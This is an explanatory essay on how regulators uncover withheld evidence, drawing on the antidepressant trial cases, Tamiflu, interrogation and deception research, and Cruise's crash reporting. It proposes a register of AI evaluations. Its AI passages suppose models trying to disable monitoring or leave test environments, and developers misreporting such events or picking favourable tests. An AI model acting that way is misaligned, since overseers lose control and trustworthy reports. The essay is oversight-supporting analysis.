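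Most of the article's figures were correct. The main results table accurately reported both failed primary outcomes, and one defence of the article was that readers could check the table and decide for themselves. But the text falsely stated that paroxetine had beaten placebo on response, and it gave the figures for a score of 8 or less where readers would expect the response figures. An attentive reader could catch this with an accuracy check, comparing the text with the table, but finding the four dropped outcomes required the protocol. The journals' reviewers came fairly close to catching the problems. A reviewer for a journal that rejected the paper noticed that two of its definitions overlapped. A reviewer for the journal that accepted it asked the authors to state their primary outcomes, and they did so without saying that both had failed.

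The documents came out through the courts. New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. In separate litigation that began the same year, GSK had to give its documents to a Californian law firm, which passed about 10,000 pages to Jureidini, its paid expert. All were confidential at first, but some became public after the firm contested their confidentiality. Jureidini and McHenry had read documents they could not cite, so Mansfield, who had not read them, checked that their article relied only on public ones.

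The documents included earlier drafts. In one, a company scientist had linked four kinds of harm to the treatment, at least as a possibility: hostility, headaches, emotional lability and deepening depression. The article as printed made that link for only one patient's headache. Nobody could have discovered the change by checking the published sentence alone.

Keller and colleagues told critics in 2003 that they believed paroxetine worked and that relying on the Hamilton scale had been a mistake. A decade later, GSK maintained that their article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and was not false, fraudulent or misleading. Jureidini and colleagues accept that sincere belief could explain the search for better outcomes, but not the confusion over response or the edits to the safety findings.

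In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included unlawfully promoting paroxetine (Paxil) for adolescents, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). The allegations also included helping to prepare and publish a misleading article. The journal attached its first warning to the article in September 2025, 24 years after publication and just after a lawyer sued to force a retraction. A judge dismissed the lawsuit, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026).

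### What the patients' records added

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed the trial according to its original protocol. Hamilton scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. The difference of 1.6 points was smaller than the 4 points that the protocol had defined as large enough to matter to patients.

The team could have learned this from the company's final report alone, because its effectiveness figures matched their own. That report, GSK's *A Multi-center, Double-blind, Placebo Controlled Study of Paroxetine and Imipramine in Adolescents* (1998), was marked "Confidential" but is now on GSK's website.

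Harms were harder to count, and the number of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour depended on the source.

| Source | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Placebo (87 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Article of 2001 | 5 | 1 |
| Company's final report | 7 | 1 |
| Reanalysis of 2015 | 11 | 2, one of them only possible |

The article and the company's report mostly recorded these events as "emotional lability", a term from the company's own coding dictionary. The article also left out side effects that affected fewer than 5% of patients, and a common problem could fall below that threshold if coders recorded it as agitation in one patient and nervousness in another. Psychiatric events appeared under "nervous system" together with headaches and dizziness, which are also common on placebo. That category had 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a ratio of less than two to one. Without the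 headaches and dizziness, there were 61 events on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, a ratio of about four to one.

Le Noury and colleagues also wanted the forms doctors had filled in for each patient, about 77,000 pages. GSK provided them after long correspondence, but only through a remote computer screen that showed one page at a time and did not allow printing. The team spent about a thousand hours on 93 of the 275 patients and found at least 1,000 pages missing. For the 31 of those 93 patients who took paroxetine, the forms recorded 159 adverse events and the company's list had 136. The list omitted a similar proportion of events for placebo patients, so the gap more likely came from careless copying than from an effort to protect the drug.

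The reanalysis also has weaknesses. Classifying an event as suicidal takes judgement, and the team acknowledged that others might count several cases differently. One member had been an expert witness against GSK, and another was Jureidini. To limit bias, the team coded the events without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and published its data so that others could recount the events.

### Seventy-four trials in the regulator's files

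*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) examined how common reporting like that of Study 329 was, using the files of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs in the United States. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application, specify the trial's methods beforehand and then report the results those methods gave. The FDA therefore knew about trials that no journal had published.

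The researchers searched for a matching article for each of 74 trials, which tested 12 antidepressants and involved 12,564 adults. If they found none, they wrote to the company with a deadline for replying. They then compared the FDA's verdict on the primary outcome with the article's most prominent result.

| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
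|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Companies had left 31% of the trials unpublished. A doctor who read every article would have found 48 positive trials out of 51 (94%), while the FDA counted 38 out of 74 (51%). The 11 articles that contradicted the FDA either omitted the failed primary outcome (nine articles) or gave it less prominence than a success on another outcome (two).

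Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes. An effect size is the gap between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores, and 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. For individual drugs, the journal figure was 11% to 69% higher. The journals had exaggerated a real benefit, since all 12 drugs still beat placebo when the researchers pooled the FDA's data.

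According to Medical News Today, some companies replied that they published results on their own websites and that some trials missing from journals were in public registries. Journals may share the blame, since editors like positive results. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit papers or editors had rejected them. According to KFF Health News' *Pharmaceutical Companies Often Do Not Publish Negative Results From Clinical Trials*, the editor of the journal that published the study said that a third of the trials the journal printed in 2003 were negative. Rejections could explain many of the 23 missing trials, but they don't explain why 11 articles featured a different outcome from the one planned.

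The FDA had all of this information before it approved the drugs. Companies had given the regulator a fuller account than they gave doctors. The 2026 inquiries into OpenAI's agents again raised the question of whether different audiences were given different counts. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team relied on paper copies colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the analysis with four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the 30 trials positive, and companies published all 15 as positive. Of the other 15, companies published seven accurately, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs. They left six unpublished and pooled the last two in one article, which handled dropouts differently from the plan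 and reported a positive result. Published articles inflated effect sizes by 0.05, half as much as for the older drugs, and not at all when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved.

### Tamiflu and the full study reports

Health agencies stockpiled Tamiflu (oseltamivir) for an influenza pandemic. In 2006, reviewers from Cochrane, a network of researchers who pool the evidence on treatments, relied on an earlier analysis of ten industry-sponsored trials. Only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

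While updating the review, the Cochrane team asked the manufacturer, Roche, for the data needed to reproduce that analysis. Roche first declined, then sent a selection of files. The reviewers could check these files but could not tell whether the rest would have changed the answer, and they warned that their earlier evidence on complications "may be unreliable". Roche later agreed to make summaries public and to give password-protected access to the full study reports.

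A clinical study report is the long account of a trial that a company prepares mainly for regulators. The one for Study 329 includes the protocol, a list of each patient's adverse events and the reasons patients dropped out. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a comparison by Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments. The institute checked study reports, trial registry entries and journal articles for 12 items that a reader needs to judge a trial, such as how patients were assigned to treatments and what the primary outcome was. Study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, registry entries on 51% and journal articles on 46%.

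Jefferson, Jones and colleagues (2014) therefore based their new Cochrane review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, on study reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. They found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by less than a day.

Critics objected to the Cochrane figure because it covered everyone who entered the trials with influenza-like symptoms, including people who turned out not to have influenza, whom an antiviral could hardly help. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports that a later analysis, funded by Roche, found a benefit of about one day in patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza and none in the others. The two results are compatible, but Cochrane's is more useful to a doctor who prescribes without a test, and the later one to a doctor whose patient has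 tested positive.

Roche's reports are now in an open database run by the *BMJ*, a medical journal. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza*, a 2023 review, took its unpublished reports from that database, so it did not require another negotiation with Roche.

### How well the remedies work

Three reforms followed from disputes like these. The first was public registration before a trial starts. Leading medical journals announced in 2004 that they would accept only registered trials, and the rate of new registrations rose by 73% within five months in 2005. But of 323 trials published in 2008, 28% were unregistered and another 14% had been registered only after they ended, according to NEJM Clinician. Turner and colleagues noted in 2022 that many journals that officially supported the rule still published trials registered late or not at all.

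Registration may help get trial results published. In the list of 30 newer antidepressant trials, all 22 with a registry number appeared in a journal in some form, though two appeared only in the pooled article. Six of the eight without a number never appeared. But many of those eight were probably older, so a general change in publishing habits could also explain the pattern.

The second reform was a duty to report results. A 2007 US law requires companies to post basic results in a public registry, with fines for those that fail to. By 2022 the government had left more than $5 billion in such fines uncollected. GSK was separately required to post the results of all the trials it sponsored, so Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) could analyse a complete set for paroxetine in *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*.

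Under the third reform, the regulator releases study reports itself, so researchers do not have to persuade the company to share them. In 2014 the European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the European Union, adopted a policy of publishing these reports for newly approved drugs, but it suspended most of this work from 2018 to 2023.

All three reforms reveal missing results, but they leave journals free to prefer positive ones. Some journals now offer "registered reports", in which editors review a study's plan and decide whether to publish before anyone has results. More than 300 journals offered the format by 2021, though few major medical journals did.

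### A register of AI evaluations

An AI developer could file a list of planned evaluations with a regulator before it has any results. Each entry would state the tasks, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts, the scoring rule and the result that would count as dangerous. Suppose the list has 60 entries and the developer's safety report covers 41. The regulator would not know what the other 19 showed, but it could ask for them by name, and the developer could not credibly claim that it had never thought of them.

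Each comparison from the drug cases has a counterpart in AI.

| Comparison | What it exposed in medicine | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol with article | Four dropped outcomes and four new ones in Study 329 | Lodged test plan with published safety report |
| Regulator's file with journals | 23 missing trials and 11 that authors presented as positive | Complete list of test runs with published results |
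| Patients' forms with company's summary | Uncounted and mislabelled harms | Transcripts of individual runs with reported failure rates |

The third comparison may matter most for AI. A developer that records a model's attempt to switch off its monitoring as a "tool error" is doing much the same thing as a drug company that records a suicide attempt as "emotional lability". Only someone who reads the transcript will notice the mislabelling.

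*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes preregistration, the practice of fixing a test plan publicly in advance, as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The study examined how safety scores change with a model's scaffold, the software that lets it use tools or work in steps. It found that the choice of scoring method alone could create an apparent effect or reverse it. A developer that picks its scoring method after seeing the results has the same freedom that Keller and colleagues had with their 27 outcomes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) sets a standard for describing tests in developers' reports. Such standards help readers judge the reported tests, but readers also need a list of planned tests made in advance to count those left out.

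*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) shows that preregistration can work for AI. The researchers tested 14 existing models, then registered their full method and the rules for which future models would qualify on 25 March 2026. Six models from four companies later met the rules. None of the six had been released at the time of registration, so the researchers could not have adjusted their method to suit them.

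An AI developer can privately try a test in an afternoon, before anyone else knows the model exists, and then register the same test as new. A drug company can hardly do this with a trial in 12 hospitals. If a dangerous model has a one in five chance of passing any version of a test, and the versions are independent, a developer that privately tries ten versions has an 89% chance of finding at least one that the model passes. It can then submit that version as its test plan. To prevent this, the regulator could add its own tests after the developer has stopped changing the model, or require software that automatically logs every run.

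Publishing automatic logs in full would create a different problem, because the important results would be hard to find. Engineers may test a model thousands of times while building it, and most of those runs are debugging. A register should therefore probably cover only the tests that a developer uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, with the full log available to inspectors.

Test plans also change for good reasons, such as when engineers find a broken task or a newer version of the model replaces the one they planned to test. Drug trials handle this with dated amendments. Study 329 cut its recruitment target midway, after a check of the scores that did not reveal who was taking which drug, and Le Noury and colleagues accepted the change because the company had recorded it in the protocol. An AI developer could likewise record what it changed, when and why, and whether anyone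 had already seen results.

AI is in one respect easier to check than a drug trial, because a regulator can cheaply repeat a disputed test if the developer has kept that version of the model. Nobody could put the same 275 teenagers through Study 329 again. Software can also search transcripts much faster than Le Noury's team could read forms one page at a time, provided the developer hands over the files instead of only showing them on a remote screen.

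## Experiments on questioning and on the wording of answers

Volkswagen's diesel cheating and the unpublished drug trials came to light because outsiders had evidence that the companies had not chosen to hand over. An oversight body often has little to go on except the answer itself. Researchers have used mock suspects, negotiators and company executives to test how well people can tell from an answer that its author is being evasive or deceptive. Close reading helped only a little, but questioners did much better when they already had some evidence and did not reveal it.

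### Asking before showing the evidence

In what police researchers call the strategic use of evidence, an interviewer hears the suspect's account before revealing the evidence. Suppose the interviewer knows that a camera filmed the suspect in a shop. The interviewer first asks for a full account of the day, then asks questions that would give an innocent person reason to mention the shop, and only then compares the account with the film. According to *Police officers' use of evidence to elicit admissions*, a guilty suspect who doesn't know what evidence the interviewer holds typically contradicts it, while an innocent one is typically forthcoming. An interviewer who starts with the evidence lets a guilty suspect build a story around it.

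An experiment published in 2006 tested whether police can learn the method. It had 82 police trainees interview 82 mock suspects, some lying and some telling the truth. Trainees who had learned the method judged correctly 85.4% of the time, and the others 56.1%, which is close to guessing. Liars also contradicted the evidence more often when a trained interviewer questioned them, so the training worked at least partly by giving interviewers a better clue.

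*Scientific Interrogation* (2025), an overview of the method, still quotes the 85.4% figure, but it comes from only 41 interviews, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 93%. The evidence for the general effect is broader. Oleszkiewicz (2021), in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, pooled experiments that compared early, late and gradual disclosure. Guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more when interviewers revealed it late or gradually. The review also found signs that small studies had distorted the results, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

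An oversight body could use the method in written questions. Suppose a regulator obtains a cloud company's log showing that a developer's model left its test environment on 12 May. The regulator could ask the developer to list every such event in the first half of the year, and check whether 12 May is on the list. If the date is missing, the regulator has reason to doubt that the rest of the list is complete. Including the date is weaker evidence that the list is complete, because the developer may have guessed that the cloud company kept a log.

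Unlike such a developer, Volkswagen's staff had seen the West Virginia road results before they answered the regulators' questions, so they could fit each explanation to the measurements.

Investigators cannot always hold evidence back. *Strategic Disclosure of Evidence* points out that European law entitles a detained suspect to know the accusation, although the accusation need not reveal all the evidence behind it. Delay can also be dangerous. If the log suggests that the model is still outside the developer's control, the regulator should show the developer the log at once and give up the test of candour.

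### True statements that mislead

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2016), in *Artful Paltering*, studied people who use true statements to create a false impression. In one experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a plot of land worth far more to a commercial developer than to a builder of houses. Each owner asked the buyer, "Are you going to use the property for commercial development?" The buyers worked for the researchers and always had commercial plans. Some admitted this, some lied, and the rest gave a true but misleading reply, such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

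| Buyer's reply | Owners who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price owners would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after owners learned the truth (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| True but misleading | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| False | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The true but misleading answer worked almost as well as the lie. The owners trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until the researchers revealed the buyers' plans. But the owners had asked a yes-or-no question, and the misleading answer contained neither a yes nor a no. Someone reading the question and answer together in a transcript would have had a fair chance of noticing this.

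People who mislead with true statements judge their own honesty more kindly than their listeners do. In an online version of the negotiation, buyers told to use misleading truths rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers, once they knew the facts, rated it at 2.8. Among buyers told to answer honestly, 20% used a misleading truth anyway. A developer's staff may therefore sincerely call a misleading answer honest, so an investigator will learn more by asking whether it was complete.

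In another experiment, participants imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start. When they could either tell the truth or send a misleading but true message, 71% chose to mislead. When they could either tell the truth or lie, 55% lied, even though the lie was more likely to sell the car. The participants were anonymous and faced no penalty, so something other than the risk of getting caught must have put some of them off lying.

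One of the five authors, Francesca Gino, later faced accusations of data tampering in other work. Harvard put Gino on leave in 2023 and asked for the retraction of four papers, according to Many Co-Authors, a website created by six of Gino's collaborators. Gino denies wrongdoing. On the website's page about this paper, *Living #49*, three co-authors state that Gino helped collect data only for a pilot survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. None of the results above come from that survey.

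### Language as a warning sign

Larcker and Zakolyukina (2012), in *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls*, tried to detect deception from words alone. They used transcripts from September 2003 to May 2007 of earnings calls, in which executives present quarterly results and take analysts' questions. They labelled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to that quarter's accounts, assuming that the executives had known the figures were wrong. They then built statistical models from counts of different kinds of words and tested them on calls that had not been used to fit them.

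Given a random pair of calls, one deceptive and one truthful, the models ranked the deceptive one as more suspicious 57% to 67% of the time, depending on the definition of a serious correction. Guessing would give 50%. In deceptive calls, both chief executives and finance chiefs used more phrases such as "you know" and "everybody knows". Deceptive chief executives also used more words of extreme enthusiasm and fewer words of anxiety, while deceptive finance chiefs used more negations under most of the definitions. Since some clues differed even between executives on the same call, there is little reason to expect them to carry over unchanged to an AI developer's letter to a regulator.

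A weak classifier does especially badly when few answers mislead. Suppose 5% of answers are misleading, and a classifier catches 65% of those but also wrongly flags 35% of the rest. Out of 2,000 answers, 100 mislead and the classifier flags 65 of them. It also flags 665 of the other 1,900. The share of flagged answers that really mislead is

$$\frac{65}{65+665} \approx 0.089,$$

or about 9%. An oversight body that treated a flag as proof would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. For flagged answers to be more often misleading than not, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 35% to below 3.5%.

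The classifier's flags are still useful for choosing which answers to follow up. An investigator with time to follow up 730 of the 2,000 answers would reach 65 of the 100 misleading ones by choosing those the classifier flagged, compared with about 37 by choosing at random.

Larcker and Zakolyukina classed 1.7% of finance chiefs' calls as deceptive under their strictest definition, which required an enforcement notice from the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

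| Calls flagged as most suspicious | Deceptive calls caught | Other calls wrongly flagged | Flagged calls that were deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 72% | 49% | 2.5% |
| Top 30% | 54% | 30% | 3.1% |
| Top 10% | 27% | 10% | 4.7% |

Stricter flagging made each flag more reliable but missed most of the deceptive calls. Even in the top tenth, about 95% of the flagged calls were not deceptive by this definition.

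### Finding the questions that nobody answered

Software can more easily detect when an executive has not answered at all. For *Non-answers during conference calls* (2019), Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina wrote a program that searches replies for phrases such as "we do not disclose those numbers" or "I don't know". They ran it on about two million questions and answers from 2002 to 2015, and it classed 11% of the replies as non-answers. Outright refusals were about twice as common as claims not to know.

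The program was tested against human judgements on 500 replies. It found 56 of the 71 non-answers (79%) and wrongly flagged 39 other replies, so 59% of its flags were correct. Its overall accuracy was 89%, only slightly above the 86% that a program would have scored on the same replies by flagging nothing.

The program missed "We are not at liberty to share that right now" because its rules did not cover that use of "share". It also can't detect a change of subject, as when the head of the software company Adobe was asked about higher prices in Australia and kept talking about the importance of a different Adobe product. In *Let me get back to you*, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2022) had software learn the signs of a non-answer from a large set of examples instead of writing the rules by hand. The software found 1,364 three-word phrases, none specific to finance, so the authors suggest using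 the list in other fields.

A modern language model given both the question and the answer could probably catch the change of subject too. But a developer can run the same model on its drafts and rewrite whatever it flags. And if an answer mentions four evaluators and omits a fifth, neither a person nor software can detect the omission from the text alone.

Executives also have ordinary reasons for not answering. Gow and colleagues found that questions mentioning products or other organisations were 6.5 percentage points more likely to go unanswered than other questions on the same call, and the gap was wider for companies facing more competition. This is consistent with executives wanting to keep secrets from rivals. Non-answers were also a weak sign of bad news, as disclosure theory predicts. Companies that were more profitable afterwards gave fewer of them, but a one standard deviation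 difference in later profitability corresponded to a difference of only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points in the rate.

### Replies that lawyers write

Most of these experiments tested one person speaking without much help. A mock suspect knows whether he is guilty and must answer within seconds. A developer's reply to a regulator may take weeks, and the lawyer who drafts it may never have seen the test logs. If the reply conflicts with the regulator's evidence, the developer may be deceiving the regulator, or the lawyer may not have known the relevant facts.

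Lawyers also weaken the clue the police method depends on, which is that innocent suspects tend to be forthcoming. A careful lawyer gives short, qualified answers whether or not the client has anything to hide. The developer can avoid contradicting the regulator's evidence by writing "we are not aware of any such event", or by asking to see that evidence before it answers.

Language clues to deception are even less reliable in written documents. Larcker and Zakolyukina chose earnings calls over annual reports because several people write and edit a report and much of its text stays the same from year to year. Even on calls, they expected rehearsal to make deception very hard for a language model to detect.

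Comparing an answer with evidence doesn't depend on tone or spontaneity, so that part of the method should still work for written replies. An oversight body can also interview engineers rather than rely only on the company's letter. One Volkswagen engineer told the California Air Resources Board what the approved script left out.

### Writing questions with fewer ways out

People often withhold bad news until someone asks about it. Rogers and colleagues describe an earlier simulation in which participants negotiated the sale of a computer with a faulty hard drive. Sellers never disclosed the fault to buyers who asked no direct question, but were far more likely to disclose it when asked directly.

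The exact wording of an answer matters too. In January 1998 a television interviewer asked President Clinton about a relationship with Monica Lewinsky, and Clinton replied that "there is not a sexual relationship". The relationship had ended months before, so the present tense made the statement true.

Suppose a regulator asks an AI developer, "Have your models shown dangerous behaviour in safety tests?" The developer could reply, "Our model does not show dangerous behaviour in our standard safety tests." The table shows what that reply could leave out and how a more precise request would cover it.

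| Part of the question | What the loose version lets the developer leave out | Tighter wording |
|---|---|---|
| Period | A failure last spring, since "does not" describes only the present | "Include every test that was under way at any time from 1 January to 30 June 2026." |
| Models | Versions that the developer abandoned or used only internally | "List each model and saved version you tested, whether or not you released it." |
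| Definitions | Behaviour that staff classed as a harmless error, and tests outside the "standard" set | "Count every run in which a model tried to disable monitoring or to leave its test environment, whatever the cause and whatever you call the test." |
| Method of search | Incidents that engineers described only in chat messages | "State which records you searched, with which terms, whom you asked, and what you did not search." |
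| Who attests | Anything that the person signing had never heard about | "The head of testing must sign that the list is complete after this search, and must describe anything withheld and give the reason." |

The developer now has to give a number, even if it is zero, and other evidence can contradict it. The signed statement matters most because, once someone has declared the list complete, any omission makes the declaration false, and a single document can prove it. The signatory may still claim an honest mistake, so the developer must also describe how it searched. That claim is harder to believe if the unreported incident is in a database the developer said it had searched.

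Precise definitions can create new gaps. The wording above would not cover a model that copied itself to another machine inside the test environment, so the developer would be entitled to leave that out. The regulator can add one broad question, such as "What else did you find that would make a reasonable reader think these models less safe?" Developers will disagree in good faith about what belongs in the answer, so the question is a poor basis for a penalty, but it lets engineers report findings they want to mention that the precise questions don't cover.

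More detailed questions may also meet more refusals. The 2021 version of *Non-answers during conference calls* reports that analysts were more likely to get a non-answer when their questions were complex, were negative in tone or asked for greater detail. A regulator can make its questions less complex by sending five short ones instead of one long one. It can't avoid asking for detail, but if a developer refuses to say how many times a model tried to disable its monitoring, the regulator at least knows where to look next.

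A very specific question can reveal what the regulator knows. If the regulator asks about 12 May, the developer will search the records for that date and explain only that event. The regulator can instead ask first about the whole half-year, which sets the period the answer must cover without revealing the log, and then ask about 12 May once it has the signed list.

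## Automated-driving crashes: Cruise's video and Tesla's missing record

Automated cars record much of what they do, so after a crash a recording often exists that would answer an investigator's main question, and the company that built the system usually holds it. In San Francisco in 2023, Cruise had a video of its driverless car dragging a woman along the street, yet three regulators finished their first conversations with the company without knowing about the dragging. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2019, Tesla said for years that it did not have the data from the moments before impact. An outside expert then found a copy in a computer from the wrecked car.

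### The car's second movement

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman on a crossing in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7 miles an hour. Cruise later explained that its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

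The Nissan's driver fled, and the first news stories blamed Cruise alone. Cruise's managers spent the night trying to correct them with a 14-second clip that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but not the dragging. At 3:45 a.m., an engineer posted in a company chat that the Cruise car had moved again, which he or she had worked out from other data. The full video, 45 seconds from nine cameras, reached staff at 6:28 a.m. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found, in a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned and made public, that more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the company met any regulator that day.

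Cruise's press staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped completely as soon as it hit the pedestrian, though senior members of the team knew by then that this was false. The company mostly left out of its accounts to regulators that the car had moved again.

### What three regulators heard, saw and received

Cruise answered to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, and to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid rides. It also had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety.

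| Agency | What Cruise said on 3 October | What Cruise showed that day | Agency asked for the video file | Cruise sent the full video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Nothing about the dragging, in the meeting or in a written report | A video that cut out before the dragging | 3 October | 3 October |
| DMV | Nothing about the dragging, in an email or in the meeting | Disputed | 10 October | 13 October |
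| Utilities commission | By telephone, that the car stopped immediately, according to the commission's analyst | Nothing | 5 October | 19 October |

No regulator in the table received the video without asking for it. NHTSA sent Cruise an upload link as their meeting ended and had the video within three hours. The utilities commission gave Cruise 14 days to respond, and Cruise took all 14. Even then, Cruise wrote that the car had pulled over but not that it had dragged someone. The analyst stated in a sworn declaration to the California Public Utilities Commission (2023) that Cruise had not offered any video by phone. The employee who made the call says he did offer it, and internal messages from before the dispute support his account.

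Cruise's staff had drafted a technical explanation in case anyone asked about the dragging, and notes from their meeting before the NHTSA call describe the car's movement as the "biggest issue". They planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". NHTSA had already asked, in an email that morning, how the car moved before and after the impact, yet one Cruise official later argued that the agency could have asked about this.

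The engineer who played the video was working from home on a poor connection, and the picture kept freezing. At least two people recalled that he also paused it at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. When an NHTSA official asked whether the car's sensors could detect that the pedestrian was trapped, he said yes. But the car tried to pull over because its system had not detected her underneath, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

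Someone on the call also said that the last thing you would want to do is move with a pedestrian underneath. Cruise's staff disagree about whether the engineer or an NHTSA official said it first. The remark was probably about the rescue, when firefighters needed the car to stay still, but nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had already moved.

### Whether the DMV saw the dragging

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the video its officials saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise told CalMatters (2023) that it had shown them the complete video several times. The California Highway Patrol, which also attended the meeting, supported the DMV's account. So did one Cruise employee, though several others believed that the officials had seen the whole video at least once. An engineer had played the video, but a forensic search of his computer did not establish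 which version he played or how much of it.

The DMV's own account is consistent with Cruise having played a full video that froze before the end. The meeting's agenda linked to a 12-second clip, but that clip ended before the Cruise car hit the woman, so it can't be the video the DMV described. When Cruise later brought a different recording, a DMV official complained that it was not the one they had seen and asked for the nine-camera view. Quinn Emanuel also thought the video had probably frozen, but it interviewed only people from Cruise, and Cruise and its owner General Motors were its clients.

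That afternoon the engineer played the same video without trouble for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. One of them asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise's staff said yes. Two Cruise employees who had never watched the full video before also noticed the movement. This makes it unlikely that all nine officials at the DMV meeting saw the ending clearly and missed the movement, though some Cruise employees remember officials looking away in shock.

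Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. It would have made little sense to hide the dragging from the DMV while sending the video to NHTSA and showing it to the city on the same day. However, employees recalled hearing secondhand that a colleague who attended the DMV meeting was relieved and felt they had "dodged a bullet". The engineer apologised to a colleague for the connection straight after that meeting, so at least two people knew that the officials might have missed something, but nobody contacted the DMV about it that day.

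### How the omission came out

The DMV wrote that it learned of the second movement from another government agency, which it did not name. The law firm JNY Law identifies the agency as NHTSA, which had held the full video since 3 October. City officials also knew, and on 6 October *Forbes* quoted a San Francisco politician as saying the car had dragged the woman 20 feet.

On 10 October the DMV asked for video from all nine cameras, starting a minute before the collision and ending when police told Cruise's remote staff to disable the car. The next day, DMV staff met with staff from the California Public Utilities Commission, who learned that the DMV was trying to get a longer video. The commission recounts this in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

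Cruise wanted to show the DMV a recording before handing one over. On 13 October it played one that lasted about nine minutes but used only six cameras. It left out the low front views that showed the impact and the pull-over most clearly. Cruise had technical reasons for the different format, according to its internal messages. DMV officials insisted on the 45-second original, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

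Cruise had not told any of the three agencies about the dragging, so they would have found nothing by comparing only its statements. The discrepancy was in the videos, since NHTSA had one that continued past the first stop and the DMV remembered one that ended there. Researchers exposed the unpublished antidepressant trials in a similar way, by comparing what companies had given the drug regulator with what they had given journals.

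The comparison would have failed if Cruise had sent everyone the same short clip, but bystanders had also posted video of where the car finally stopped. One of Cruise's engineers pointed out to colleagues that anyone could compare that video with footage from before the impact and work out that the car had moved.

### A false report and four penalties

On its crash form, NHTSA asks for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise filed its first report about an hour after sending NHTSA the full video, and the report did not mention the dragging. Some employees said they had thought the form covered only the collision, but that reading is hard to defend given the word "post-crash". Because NHTSA had asked for those details, omitting them made the report false, and NHTSA already had the video that proved it.

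The way Cruise prepared its reports suggests carelessness as much as deceit. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging wrote the first report and sent it for approval to lawyers who did know. For the ten-day report, he asked colleagues whether there was any news of the incident or of the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that he had no news of her medical condition. The paralegal thought this answered both questions and reported that there were no updates. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November, after General Motors pressed it to do so.

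By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's permits, on 24 October. It gave two grounds: the cars were not safe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Three financial penalties followed in 2024:

- In June, Cruise agreed to pay the utilities commission $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). It had first offered $75,000, and a judge at the California Public Utilities Commission had asked why it should not pay more.
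- In September, under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise agreed to a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also added missing details to its reports on four other crashes, all at low speed.
- In November, Cruise accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the terms within three years.

A company breaks the utilities commission's rules if it misleads the commission by leaving out essential facts, whether or not it meant to mislead. The criminal charge, by contrast, alleged that Cruise gave NHTSA a false record with the intent to impede or influence the investigation. Cruise accepted responsibility for that charge ten months after its own law firm had found no proof of intent to mislead. Companies settle for many reasons, so the agreement is weak evidence of what any particular employee intended.

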